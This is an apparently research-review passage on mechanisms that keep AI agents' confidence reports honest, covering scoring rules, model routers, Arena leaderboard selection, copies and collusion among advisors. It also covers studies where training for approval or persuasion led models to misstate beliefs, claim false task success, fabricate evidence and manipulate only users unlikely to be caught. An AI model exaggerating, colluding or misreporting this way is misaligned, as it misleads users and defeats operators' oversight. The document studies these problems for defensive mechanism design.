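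The tool also made the models less honest under the plain Brier score. The crossing rate was 75.3% with the tool and 51.6% without it, presumably because the list showed the models that exaggerating benefited them. If so, unaided models exaggerate less partly because they don't calculate what they would gain, and an operator should not expect this restraint to last as models get better at that calculation.

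The remaining experiments replaced the models' choices with a program that picks the report with the highest expected reward. They show what each rule encourages and how much damage exaggeration does, but not how models behave. Under the plain Brier score, the program's selections never matched the honest ones. The final document ranking scored 0.328 on a standard quality scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.452 under the pivot mechanism and 0.453 when the platform used the initial confidences directly.

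A similar test used 50 faults in a PostgreSQL database, each with one or two causes. Six specialist agents examined every fault, and the platform forwarded the findings of two. Diagnosis succeeded in 62.7% of cases under the plain Brier score and in 90.7% under the pivot mechanism.

DeepSeek had the most accurate initial confidences in the document task, with a mean squared error of 0.138 against more than 0.5 for both Qwen models. Yet under the plain Brier score the program moved DeepSeek's reports by 0.668 on average, over three times as far as the others'. This is likely because DeepSeek gave its poor documents low confidence and its rivals did not, so its reports had to move further to reach the cutoff. A cautious agent can therefore have the most to gain from lying when its rivals are overconfident.

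Better calibration did not solve the problem either. When the agents first discussed their confidence with each other, their mean squared error fell from 0.414 to 0.198. The program still moved the revised reports by 0.221 on average under the plain Brier score, and only 2.5% of the selections matched the ones the revised beliefs would have produced.

### Errors in the calculation

Both repairs recover the honest reports perfectly when the calculations are exact, but they differ when the calculations contain errors. Zhou and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the program's estimates of its rewards. The resulting reports changed the selection in 18.6% of cases when the platform only deducted the benefit, and in 11.2% under the pivot mechanism. Raising η to about 8 would give the simpler rule similar protection, but with random audits it would also multiply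 the variance of the score payments by 64.

Misjudging the benefit does more harm. When the true value of a place differed by 5% from the platform's estimate, the pivot mechanism produced the honest selection 46.5% of the time and the simpler rule about 15% of the time. The threshold formula shows why such a small error matters. If a place is worth 1.05 and the platform deducts 1, an agent keeps 0.05 of the benefit, which is enough to make an overstatement of 0.22 profitable under the simpler rule. Under the pivot mechanism, an agent can profitably take the lower place only from a rival whose report is within about 0.07 of its own belief. If the platform deducts too much, agents gain by understating their confidence to avoid selection.

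Zhou and colleagues prove that no finite η protects either rule against a benefit the platform has overlooked, however small, because an agent can always be close enough to the cutoff to gain by lying. For example, a developer may earn a fee for each call to its model, or may use records of successful selections to win customers, and neither benefit appears in the platform's accounts.

Rare audits create a different problem by making payments more variable. When the platform audited each agent with a probability of 0.1, the variance of payments was 15 times the full-audit level in the document task and 30 times in the database task. In more than half of the rounds, it audited nobody. The test used fixed reports, so it does not show whether agents would behave differently if audits were rare.

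Agents that dislike risk, like the analyst in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, would probably misreport their confidence. The pivot mechanism is particularly vulnerable to this because it charges agents every time but credits them only after an audit. Suppose an agent believes 0.8 and displaces a rival who reported 0.7 for a place worth 1. If one case in ten is audited, the agent pays a certain 0.7 for an 8% chance of receiving 10. A cautious agent might prefer to understate its belief and let the rival have the place.

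### Raising the bar

A platform that cannot adjust payments may be able to adjust the cutoff for approval. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies an AI agent that reports how likely an action is to succeed. The agent is rewarded under a proper scoring rule and also gets permission to act if its report reaches a fixed cutoff. In the paper's example, the operator wants to approve every action with at least a 0.4 chance of success, and approval is worth 0.09 to the agent in units of Brier score.

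If the operator sets the bar at 0.4, an agent that believes 0.1 loses 0.3² = 0.09 in expected score by claiming 0.4, and approval is worth just enough to make up for this. If the operator sets the bar at 0.7 instead, approval just makes up for the loss to an agent that believes 0.4, and any agent with a lower belief would lose more than it gained by claiming 0.7. The operator then approves exactly the right actions, although every agent with a belief between 0.4 and 0.7 reports 0.7. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that such a bar works for any strictly proper score, provided that approval is not worth too much.

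In the example the limit is 0.36. Above it, an agent with a belief below 0.4 would claim certainty, so no bar could exclude it. The operator also needs a good estimate of the benefit. If approval were really worth 0.16, a bar of 0.7 would let in agents with beliefs as low as 0.3. The reports also lose some information. Agents with beliefs below 0.4 or above 0.7 still report them honestly, but beliefs of 0.45 and 0.65 both become a report of 0.7, so anyone combining the probabilities in a forecast could not tell them apart.

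The method does not transfer directly to a contest for two places, where the cutoff depends on the rivals' reports. The platform could replace the sharp cutoff with a random choice in which higher reports are more likely to win, as Boutilier suggests for decisions in general. Suppose that, over some range of reports, the chance of a place rises by two percentage points for each percentage point of reported confidence. With v = 0.1 and η = 1, every agent in that range does best to overstate its confidence by 0.1, and the platform can subtract this amount. But the platform will sometimes choose a worse agent, and Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no linear rule of this kind can separate good agents from bad ones perfectly.

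### Whether the exaggeration is strategic

Zhou and colleagues told the models what a place was worth, so their experiment shows that models respond to a stated incentive but leaves open whether they seek influence when nobody mentions it. The result fits a wider pattern. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) reviews research on language models in marketplaces and reports a recurring finding that the models behave worse once honesty and payoff diverge.

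Competition may raise confidence even without a reward. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) reports on 60 debates among ten models, which privately rated their own chances of winning after each round. Their average confidence rose from 72.9% to 83%. Even when models debated identical copies of themselves and knew that their chance was exactly 50%, their confidence rose to 57.1%. The neutral condition in the selection experiment controls for being asked twice but not for this effect of competition. But the agents competed for places in both of the other conditions, and adding a Brier score cut the increase by two thirds, so competition alone cannot explain the inflation.

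*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' average stated confidence hardly changed when the penalty for a wrong answer rose. This is compatible with the selection results, because the penalty gave models a reason to decline questions but not to state a different probability. An honest model would also have stated the same confidence.

In the experiment by Arghal and colleagues, a user pays the agent a fee for each task she delegates. The model had access to its true chance of success, but the prompt also told it that it was "STRATEGIC" and that a strategic agent's signal need not match the truth. The model claimed high confidence on between 56% and 86% of the tasks it would probably fail, depending on which of five prompt wordings it received. All of these results come from one model, gpt-oss-120b.

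On real mathematics questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, but exaggeration explains only part of the change. Stated confidence rose by 0.035, while accuracy fell by 0.061, for reasons the researchers could not identify. The reports also became less informative. Answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.9 were right 86.8% of the time when the model had no incentive and 74.0% of the time when it had one.

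The pivot mechanism's guarantee covers only agents that care about the current round alone. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is never an equilibrium in their two-round game, even though the agent cares about the future and has a reputation to protect. If the user believed the agent was honest, she would attribute a failure to bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate its confidence without damaging its reputation for honesty. An agent may also claim low confidence to avoid a task and hide its weakness, since the user sees results only for tasks she delegates. Random audits of unselected agents would prevent them from hiding weakness this way.

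Here too, the model exaggerated less than its interests warranted. In states where the only equilibrium was to claim high confidence on every hard task, it did so 72% of the time. Its stated expectations suggest that it held back because it was too pessimistic about the outcome. On average, it put the user's chance of accepting a confident offer at 68%, although she was certain to accept, and it underestimated how well its reputation would survive a failure.

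The researchers estimate that a user who took the agent's reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could gain by delegating to an honest agent. If she knew how often the agent exaggerates, she would recover less than a third of that loss, because the agent gives the same confident report for both easy and hard tasks.

A platform can only partly fix exaggerated confidence by correcting reports afterwards. *Agora* (2026) describes an auction in which agents bid for parts of a task, and a calibration step adjusts their stated confidence to reflect verified competence. This step can correct habitual overconfidence, but it needs a lot of data, and a correction learned from past reports will be wrong once agents change how much they exaggerate. It also cannot separate reports that have become identical. In the mathematics experiment, 56% of the reports made under the incentive were exactly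 1.

Platforms could instead measure belief as Zhou and colleagues did, by asking for each agent's confidence before telling it what depends on the answer. This gives the model no stated reason to exaggerate, but its confidence may still be inaccurate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that more capable models are often no better at predicting their own success. An early answer also may not reflect what the model believes. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests whether it does, and compares plain requests for a probability with requests that announce a Brier score. The method would also fail if a model had learned in training that confident answers get it selected, since it would then exaggerate without being told the stakes.

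## Model routers, leaderboards and copies of one model

A model router forwards each user's query to one of several language models. It estimates the quality and cost of each model's answer, then picks the best combination for that user. Commercial routers such as OpenRouter, Eden AI and Martian connect users with many competing providers. Only the chosen provider earns a fee and sees the user's prompt, which may help it improve its next model. A provider can attract more queries by cutting its price, although *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game* (2025) notes that the extra demand may degrade its service. It can also attract queries by appearing better than it is.

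A lot of traffic can be at stake. Arena, which runs a popular public leaderboard of language models, also has a router called Max. Arena's *Introducing Max* says the router uses more than five million user votes to choose a model for each prompt. Arena's *Multimodal Max* reports that Max spread text prompts over many models but sent 62% of prompts with images to a single one.

### Routing on claimed quality

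*The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) simulated a router that takes models' claims about their own quality at face value. The ten models had true quality between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven claimed roughly their true quality. The other three overstated their quality by 0.35 to 0.45, which put them at the top of the list. Each routing method handled 100 tasks.

| Routing method | Average output quality | Tasks sent to inflating delegates |
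|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.68 | 25% |
| Highest claimed quality | 0.55 | 100% |
| Highest verified quality | 0.95 | 0% |

Prakash built the inflation into the simulation. The delegates were only quality scores with some random noise, so no model chose to exaggerate. The experiment shows how much damage inflated claims can do, but not whether models would make them. The 0.95 is also built in, because the router in that condition knew every delegate's true quality.

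Following claims was worse than choosing at random in only 10 of 36 variations of the simulation, mostly those with many dishonest delegates and large exaggerations. This is because the router does worse than chance only if the delegate with the highest claim is below average. If the best honest delegate claims 0.95, an exaggeration of 0.10 can put a delegate on top only if its true quality is above 0.85, and that delegate is still a good choice. An exaggeration of 0.45 can put a delegate with a true quality of 0.51 on top.

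Prakash also ran a small test with real models, again assigning the claims. The models were Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and a version of Haiku restricted to answers of one or two sentences. Prakash gave the restricted version the highest claim. On ten reasoning tasks, the answers averaged 8.90 out of 10 when the router followed the claims and 9.30 when it chose at random. Routing by verified quality, which meant always choosing Sonnet, also scored 9.30, no better than chance. Sonnet also judged the answers, which makes such small differences hard to interpret.

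The proposed fix labels each claim with its source: the model itself, the router's records, a trusted third party or an external benchmark. A router can then ignore what models claim about themselves. Prakash has not built a system for certifying claims, and certification would give providers a reason to influence the certifier or the benchmark.

### Two auctions for queries

An auction can make false claims expensive without anyone checking them in advance. Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, propose one called EA-RAM, in which providers bid for each query:

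1. Each provider reports the probability p that the router's evaluator will accept its answer, and its cost c. Its score is V·p − c, where V is the value of an accepted answer.
2. The provider with the highest score gets the query, as long as that score is positive.
3. The winner answers, and the evaluator accepts or rejects the answer. The winner receives V if the answer is accepted and nothing otherwise. In either case it pays the runner-up's score, or zero if that is negative.

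Suppose V is 20. Provider A has a 90% chance of acceptance and a cost of 8, so its score is 10. Provider B has a 60% chance and a cost of 1, so its score is 11. B wins and expects a profit of 12 − 10 − 1 = 1. If A claimed 99%, its score would be 11.8 and it would win, but the evaluator would still accept its answer only 90% of the time, so A's expected profit would be 18 − 11 − 8 = −1.

EA-RAM makes the score truthful, but not necessarily the probability and cost behind it. Provider A gets the same score from reporting a 90% chance of a good answer and a cost of 8 as from reporting 100% and a cost of 10, so the score doesn't show how likely the answer is to be good. The score also depends on what the evaluator will accept, which may differ from what is right. A provider whose answers are right 60% of the time but accepted 90% of the time does best to base its bid on 90%.

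Chen, Xin and colleagues prove a limit on the value lost through such errors, but it is loose. If providers' predictions and the evaluator's verdicts both contain errors large enough to turn a 50% chance into 62%, the limit for V = 20 is 10, while the best provider in the paper's simulation contributes only 5.25. Exact truthfulness also requires that a provider learn nothing new about its own chance of acceptance from rivals' bids. If those bids could shift that chance by 0.05, the provider might gain up to 1 by misreporting.

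On RouterBench, a collection of recorded answers from 11 older models, EA-RAM gave the best average quality for a given range of costs on all six benchmarks. It led the best rival method by 0.0003 to 0.030 on a 0-to-1 scale. Small neural networks stood in for the providers and submitted their predictions unaltered, so the test measured routing accuracy, not honesty.

*Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) deals with private costs instead. Its auction, STAR, assigns all the tasks in a workflow at once, because a new provider has to process the accumulated text again. Each provider reports its cost per unit of work and is paid, for each unit it wins, the highest cost it could have reported and still won that unit. If a provider has a cost of 3 and would win a task with any report up to 5, it is paid 5 whether it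 reports 3 or 4, and it loses the task if it reports 6.

STAR also handicaps providers whose costs are usually low, since they could otherwise collect payments far above their costs. In synthetic tests, compared with a truthful auction that had no handicap, the handicap reduced users' payments by 22% to 31% when providers had very different cost distributions, and by 1% to 3% when the distributions had the same shape.

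STAR leaves out quality. It assumes a public list of the providers able to do each task, so it has no defence against a provider that gets onto the list by exaggerating its ability. Neither auction accounts for what a provider gains from being chosen beyond its payment. A provider that values the user's data or later traffic would subtract that value from its cost. If seeing the prompt were worth 2 to provider A in the EA-RAM example, A would bid 12 and take the query from B. The router would not lose money, because A would pay B's score of 11, but the query would go to a less efficient provider.

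### Keeping the best of many entries

An operator who distrusts providers' claims can base a router on a leaderboard instead. Arena's *Routing Modes* describes a service that selects models from live leaderboard rankings. On Arena, formerly LMArena and Chatbot Arena, a user submits a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for analysing paired contests, turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

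*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some developers had privately tested many unreleased variants and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 variants before its Llama 4 release, plus 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested 10. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer with 27 variants then released one model, which took second place. LMArena said afterwards, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that its ranked model was customised for human preference.

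Keeping the best of several scores raises the published score even if every variant is equally good. Suppose each measured score is 10 points too high or 10 points too low, with equal probability. A single variant's score is right on average. With two variants, the higher score is 10 points too high three times in four and 10 points too low one time in four, so it averages 5 points too high. With five variants, it averages about 9.4 points too high.

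Real measurement errors are roughly bell-shaped and shrink as votes accumulate. The table estimates how many points luck alone adds to the best score when all variants are equally good and face evenly matched opponents.

| Variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues' simulation found a larger effect, about 50 points for 20 variants, while a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated spread between variants was arbitrary. It put the gain at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table, and said even this gain disappears as new users vote on the released model.

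Singh and colleagues tested the effect directly by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped. But a developer who can choose which score to publish benefits from that error, and near the top of a ranking a few points can move a model several places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance.

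Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the simulation fails to separate luck from real differences between variants, and that the purpose of a benchmark is to find the best variant. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants and the measurement error each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The variant with the highest score will, on average, appear 28 points better than a typical one. About 14 of those points are real, and the other 14 are luck and will disappear with fresh votes.

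The 14 points are real only in the sense that voters prefer that variant. If all 27 variants give equally accurate advice and differ only in tone or length, the points measure tone or length, and fresh votes will not remove them. Singh and colleagues also found that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

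### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every variant and to limit how many each provider could test, for example to three at a time. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, includes neither measure. Providers may still test several variants anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw variants during testing. But once testing of a publicly available model has begun, they cannot stop it or hide the score.

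Under its 2026 policy, Arena addresses luck by marking the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. In 2025 it had promised this only for developers that tested more than ten variants at once, and had specified 2,000 new votes. The 2026 policy drops the threshold of ten but no longer specifies the number of votes. If a model appears on the leaderboard before its public release, the provider must also confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. Arena does not require providers to disclose how many variants they tested, so readers cannot estimate how much of a preliminary score is luck.

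Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* also reports that in May 2026 Arena began counting votes from the middle of conversations and found that models had an advantage when a model from the same developer had written the earlier replies. Arena now corrects for this statistically. In October it introduced an Alignment Index, which scores models on failures in real agent sessions, such as taking unauthorised actions and falsely claiming to have completed a task. This index is closer to a measure of honesty than user votes are, although a developer could also select model variants that score well on it.

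### Entering copies

A developer can also enter several copies of one model and keep them all in the competition. If an aggregator gives every advisor the same starting weight, a model with three rivals starts with 25% of the total. Three copies of it would together start with 50%.

Under Weighted-Score Update (WSU), the truthful rule that compares each advisor's loss with the weighted average, three identical copies gain and lose weight in the same proportion, so they behave like one advisor with three times the starting weight. If a rival's average loss is 0.05 lower and η = 0.1, the rival takes about 220 rounds to match the copies' combined weight. If the rival is only equally accurate, it never catches up.

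The betting rule behind WSU is sybilproof, meaning a participant gains nothing by splitting a fixed stake among several identities. Chen, Devanur and colleagues list this among the rule's standard properties. WSU loses this protection when the aggregator gives each new identity its own stake. An operator can restore it by giving each developer one starting weight to divide among its entries.

Lotteries are even more vulnerable to copies. ELF, the truthful contest that picks its winner partly at random, gives equally accurate entrants equal chances, so a developer who entered 91 copies of a model against nine equally accurate rivals would win 91% of the time. Under the highest-score rule, identical copies would only tie with each other, but a developer can still raise its chance of winning by submitting deliberately different entries.

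Copies cause a different problem when the aggregator consults one advisor at a time and has to try each one to learn how good it is. *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication* (Shin, Lee and Ok, 2021) studies this problem using UCB1, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to each option's average reward. The bonus is √(2·ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the algorithm has tried that option. Every new copy therefore starts with a large bonus, regardless of the original's record.

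Suppose the best model succeeds 90% of the time and another always fails. Over 10,000 queries, UCB1 would try the failing model about 20 times. If its developer entered 100 copies, UCB1 would try each about 20 times, sending about 2,000 queries to a model that never succeeds. Shin, Lee and Ok prove that under UCB1 every developer gains by adding copies, however many it already has. With enough copies, the aggregator's average regret no longer shrinks to zero.

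Their alternative, H-UCB, first picks a developer using that developer's overall average and bonus, then picks one of the developer's models in the same way. The developer with 100 failing copies would receive about 20 queries in total. Copies also make it harder for the algorithm to find a developer's best model, so developers gain nothing by adding them. Entering without copies is never worse than copying but may be no better, so the researchers suggest a small fee per entry to break ties. Regret grows only like ln T if developers respond by not copying.

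A developer may not know which of its models is best when it enters them. *Replication-proof Bandit Mechanism Design with Bayesian Agents* (Shin, Esmaeili and Hajiaghayi, 2023) extends the analysis to developers who know only the distribution their models' quality is drawn from. It gives an algorithm that still removes the incentive to copy, with a regret bound that matches the earlier one. These methods do not need to detect copies, but they rely on accurate records of who owns each entry, so a developer that registers under several names could defeat them.

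### Advisors that coordinate their reports

Separate advisors can also gain weight by agreeing on what to report. Suppose three advisors have equal weights under WSU. Two of them believe that an event has probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the third reports 0.5. If the first two are honest and the event happens, the squared errors are 0.64, 0.04 and 0.25, with an average of 0.31. The pair's new weights are

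- the advisor that reported 0.2: 1/3 × (1 − 0.33η)
- the advisor that reported 0.8: 1/3 × (1 + 0.27η)

Together, the two advisors hold a weight of 2/3 − 0.02η if the event happens. If it doesn't, they swap places and the total is the same. If both report 0.5 instead, all three advisors have the same loss and the two keep their joint weight of 2/3. Coordinating therefore raises their joint weight by 0.02η in either case.

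In general, a group with joint weight W that replaces its reports with their weighted average gains

η × W(1 − W) × (variance of the reports within the group)

Here the variance is 0.09, so the gain is 2/3 × 1/3 × 0.09 × η = 0.02η. The gain is zero if the members already agree or if the group includes every advisor. If the pair reports honestly, this 0.02η goes to the third advisor instead. Chen, Devanur and colleagues found this arbitrage in the underlying betting rule.

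Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, prove that a group can arbitrage every strictly proper score for a yes-or-no event. Whenever its members disagree, some common report earns them more in total than their separate reports would, whatever the outcome. The result extends to relative scores like those behind WSU, provided the group has at least two advisors but doesn't include all of them. It also applies to raw weight under multiplicative weights, where honesty maximises a group's total only if its members agree.

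The advisors don't have to know about the scheme. A web portal could collect forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8, submit 0.5 for both, and pay each forecaster what their original forecast would have earned. With Brier scores, the portal would keep 0.18 whatever the outcome.

The two advisors in the WSU example would agree to coordinate only if one could compensate the other, or if they had a common owner who cared about their total weight. Otherwise they would refuse, because each thinks the other is wrong and so expects its own weight to rise by 0.05η if both are honest.

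The aggregator's forecast in this example is 0.5 with or without coordination, so the harm appears later. The aggregator would have used honest reports to shift weight towards whichever advisor was closer, but it can't tell from identical reports who is better. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, list this loss of track records among the harms of collusion. The aggregator also cannot see that the advisors disagreed or apply its own weights to their opinions. It cannot work out their beliefs from the common report either, because a range of common reports can be profitable for the same beliefs. If three experts believe 40%, 50% and 90%, any common report between about 55% and 64% guarantees them a profit.

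Neyman and Roughgarden found a payment rule that is strictly proper and rules out arbitrage. With m advisors, advisor i receives

s(own report) − (m − 1)² × s(average of the others' reports) + α × q

where s is a quadratic score and q is the probability that the others' average gave to the actual outcome. The number α must be negative or at least 2(m − 1)² times the number of possible outcomes. The first two terms make a group's total payment depend only on the average of its reports, so replacing 0.2 and 0.8 with two reports of 0.5 changes nothing. The last term ensures that changing the average lowers the total under at least one outcome. An aggregator cannot use these payments directly as weights, because their sum varies with the reports, while weights must always sum to one.

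### When the advisors are one model

Instances of one model can coordinate without exchanging messages. If a developer trains a model on the combined reward of all its instances, training reinforces whatever reporting habit raises the total, and every instance acquires that habit.

The arbitrage-free rule is a poor defence here because it protects against groups whose members disagree. Suppose two instances both believe 0.8, a third advisor reports 0.5, and α is 16, the smallest positive value allowed. Each instance acting alone would report 0.8, but their expected total payment is highest if both report 1. If α is −1, it is highest if both report 0. Neyman and Roughgarden call this kind of gain, which every member expects but no one can guarantee, expected arbitrage. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) presents two mechanisms and claims that they exclude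 expected arbitrage as well.

WSU works better here. Over a single round, a group's joint weight depends on its own average loss, and instances that share a belief minimise that loss by reporting the belief. Instances that have read different documents may disagree, and could then gain by averaging their reports, but only if they can see each other's reports first. An instance that can't see the others' reports minimises the group's expected loss by reporting its own belief. An aggregator can therefore keep the instances honest for that round by collecting all their reports before any of them can communicate.

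Copies of one model can make a combined forecast worse even when they all report honestly. In the study of AI prediction markets, ten copies of Llama 3.1 bet against each other, and their errors had a correlation of 0.70. Suppose an aggregator combines ten such copies with four other models whose errors are independent, and every advisor has a mean squared error of 1. If all 14 advisors get equal weight, the copies get 71% of the total and the average has a mean squared error of 0.39. If each of the five models gets a fifth of the weight instead, with the ten copies splitting their fifth, the error falls to 0.19.

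The same grouping helps when an aggregator evaluates track records. If it scores ten instances of one model separately and follows the one with the best record, it will overestimate that instance for the same reason that a leaderboard overestimates the best of ten variants. Pooling their records avoids this and gives a more precise estimate of the model's accuracy. The aggregator can group instances only if it knows which model is behind each advisor. The protocol that Prakash extends has a field for the model family, but a provider can misstate the family as easily as it can exaggerate quality, so the aggregator needs independent verification of both.

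## Models trained to be chosen or followed

The models that exaggerated to win one of two places had been told by the researchers what a place was worth. Training can create the same incentive in a model that hasn't been told about any reward. Several studies have trained models to be chosen, believed or followed, and measured how their honesty changed.

### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 personas played by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the version that most personas preferred. In a variant called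 text feedback, the model also learned to predict the personas' comments. The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful.

The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained one, in percentage points above 50%. The last two columns give the share of messages that an automated judge flagged as false or misleading.

| Task | Model | Gain | Flagged before | Flagged after |
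|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled. Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing reported in the paper's abstract is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. The judge varied by more than that across three runs on the untrained model's pitches, flagging 1.76% once and 2.54% twice.

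GPT-4o judged each message by comparing it with its source. Human annotators agreed with it on 18 of 20 sales examples, half of which were flagged. That sample is too small to rule out GPT-4o wrongly flagging 1% of honest pitches. At that rate, more than two fifths of the flags on Llama's original pitches would be false alarms. A constant rate of false alarms would not explain an increase in flags, but GPT-4o may also be more likely to flag a more emphatic style.

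El and Zou repeated the experiment with personas defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. On average, misrepresentation in sales again rose, by 18%, but election disinformation did not change. In a test with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain in appeal was not limited to simulated customers.

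Some of the dishonesty may come from fine-tuning itself rather than the audience's choices. When Qwen learned only to imitate the preferred sales pitches, flagged misrepresentation rose by 57%, but its win rate rose by less than a tenth of a point. El and Zou compare their trained models only with the untrained ones. Comparing them with a model trained on randomly picked pitches would show how much the audience's preferences contributed.

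### Approval before the outcome is known

A shopper who rates an assistant at the end of a conversation doesn't yet know whether the advice was good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models as shopping assistants on these ratings, with a larger Llama model playing the shopper. Only the assistant could see the products' features. The researchers scored each outcome at 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product, less for a more expensive suitable one, −1 for an unsuitable one and 0 for buying nothing. During training, satisfaction rose but the average score fell below zero, so shoppers would have done better on average by buying nothing.

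*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same group, measured how often Llama-3-8B told shoppers that the cheapest product had the feature they wanted. When the model had no information about the feature, it made this claim 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

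To estimate what the models believed, the researchers asked them the same questions in multiple-choice form and recorded the probability of each answer. After training, the correlation between these estimated beliefs and the models' claims was 0.29 lower. The drop came more from the models no longer reporting what they knew than from confusion about the products. Multiple-choice probabilities measure belief imperfectly, but this comparison is stronger evidence of misreporting than a count of false statements, which would include honest mistakes.

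The fix in *RLHS* is to delay the rating until the rater has seen a model's simulation of what happens after the purchase. With delayed ratings, satisfaction and the shopper's real benefit rose together. In one example, the assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the shopper wanted, while the one trained on delayed ratings admitted that none did. Errors in the simulation don't give the assistant a reason to lie, as long as its claims cannot influence the simulation.

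Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had earlier found similar behaviour when they trained Llama-3-8B on simulated thumbs-up ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). The model learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when its booking tool had failed. In another setting, only 2% of users would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and behaved well with everyone else, so an audit that averaged over users could easily have missed the problem. Using a second model to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but in others the trained model learned subtler manipulation.

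The best-known result with human raters is now in doubt. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers. After the model was trained on human preferences, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the code, which made the training unrealistic. When they fixed the bugs for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

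### Rewarding a change of mind

Other researchers have rewarded influence directly. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents in simple multiplayer games earned a bonus for affecting what other agents did. Each agent predicted how the others would have acted if it had behaved differently, and it earned a larger bonus when its choice made a bigger difference to their actions. Agents with this reward earned more as a group than agents without it, and they learned to use a communication channel.

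That reward does not require messages to be true. But the other agents were learning too, and an agent that loses by acting on a message will learn to ignore it, so a sender keeps its influence only by being useful. The simulated customers in El and Zou's experiment had no such defence, because they never received the product and did not learn from one pitch to the next.

Language models can also learn to change beliefs directly. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B to persuade one other model and found that it also became better at persuading two models it had not trained with. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, measured how such training affects honesty. Their models played the prosecutor in trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each case came with a fixed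 list of evidence, so the researchers could count any factual claim the list did not support as a fabrication. A larger model played the juror and stated its probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. The reward was the total rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

When a juror's probability started at 0.1, Qwen3-4B raised it by 0.49 before training and by 0.86 after 100 training steps. Its fabrications rose from about one per case to more than six. The models also fabricated more in two tasks they had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

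Not all of these fabrications were lies. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether claims the models had invented were true, the trained models accepted more of them than the untrained models, even though the inventions had become easier to spot. The trained models accepted still more when asked in the middle of a trial. Here, unlike in the shopping experiment, training seems to have damaged the models' judgement as well as their reports. A test that compares an advisor's reports with its beliefs would miss this, because an advisor that believes its exaggerations is reporting honestly. A scoring rule would still penalise the advisor once the outcome is known.

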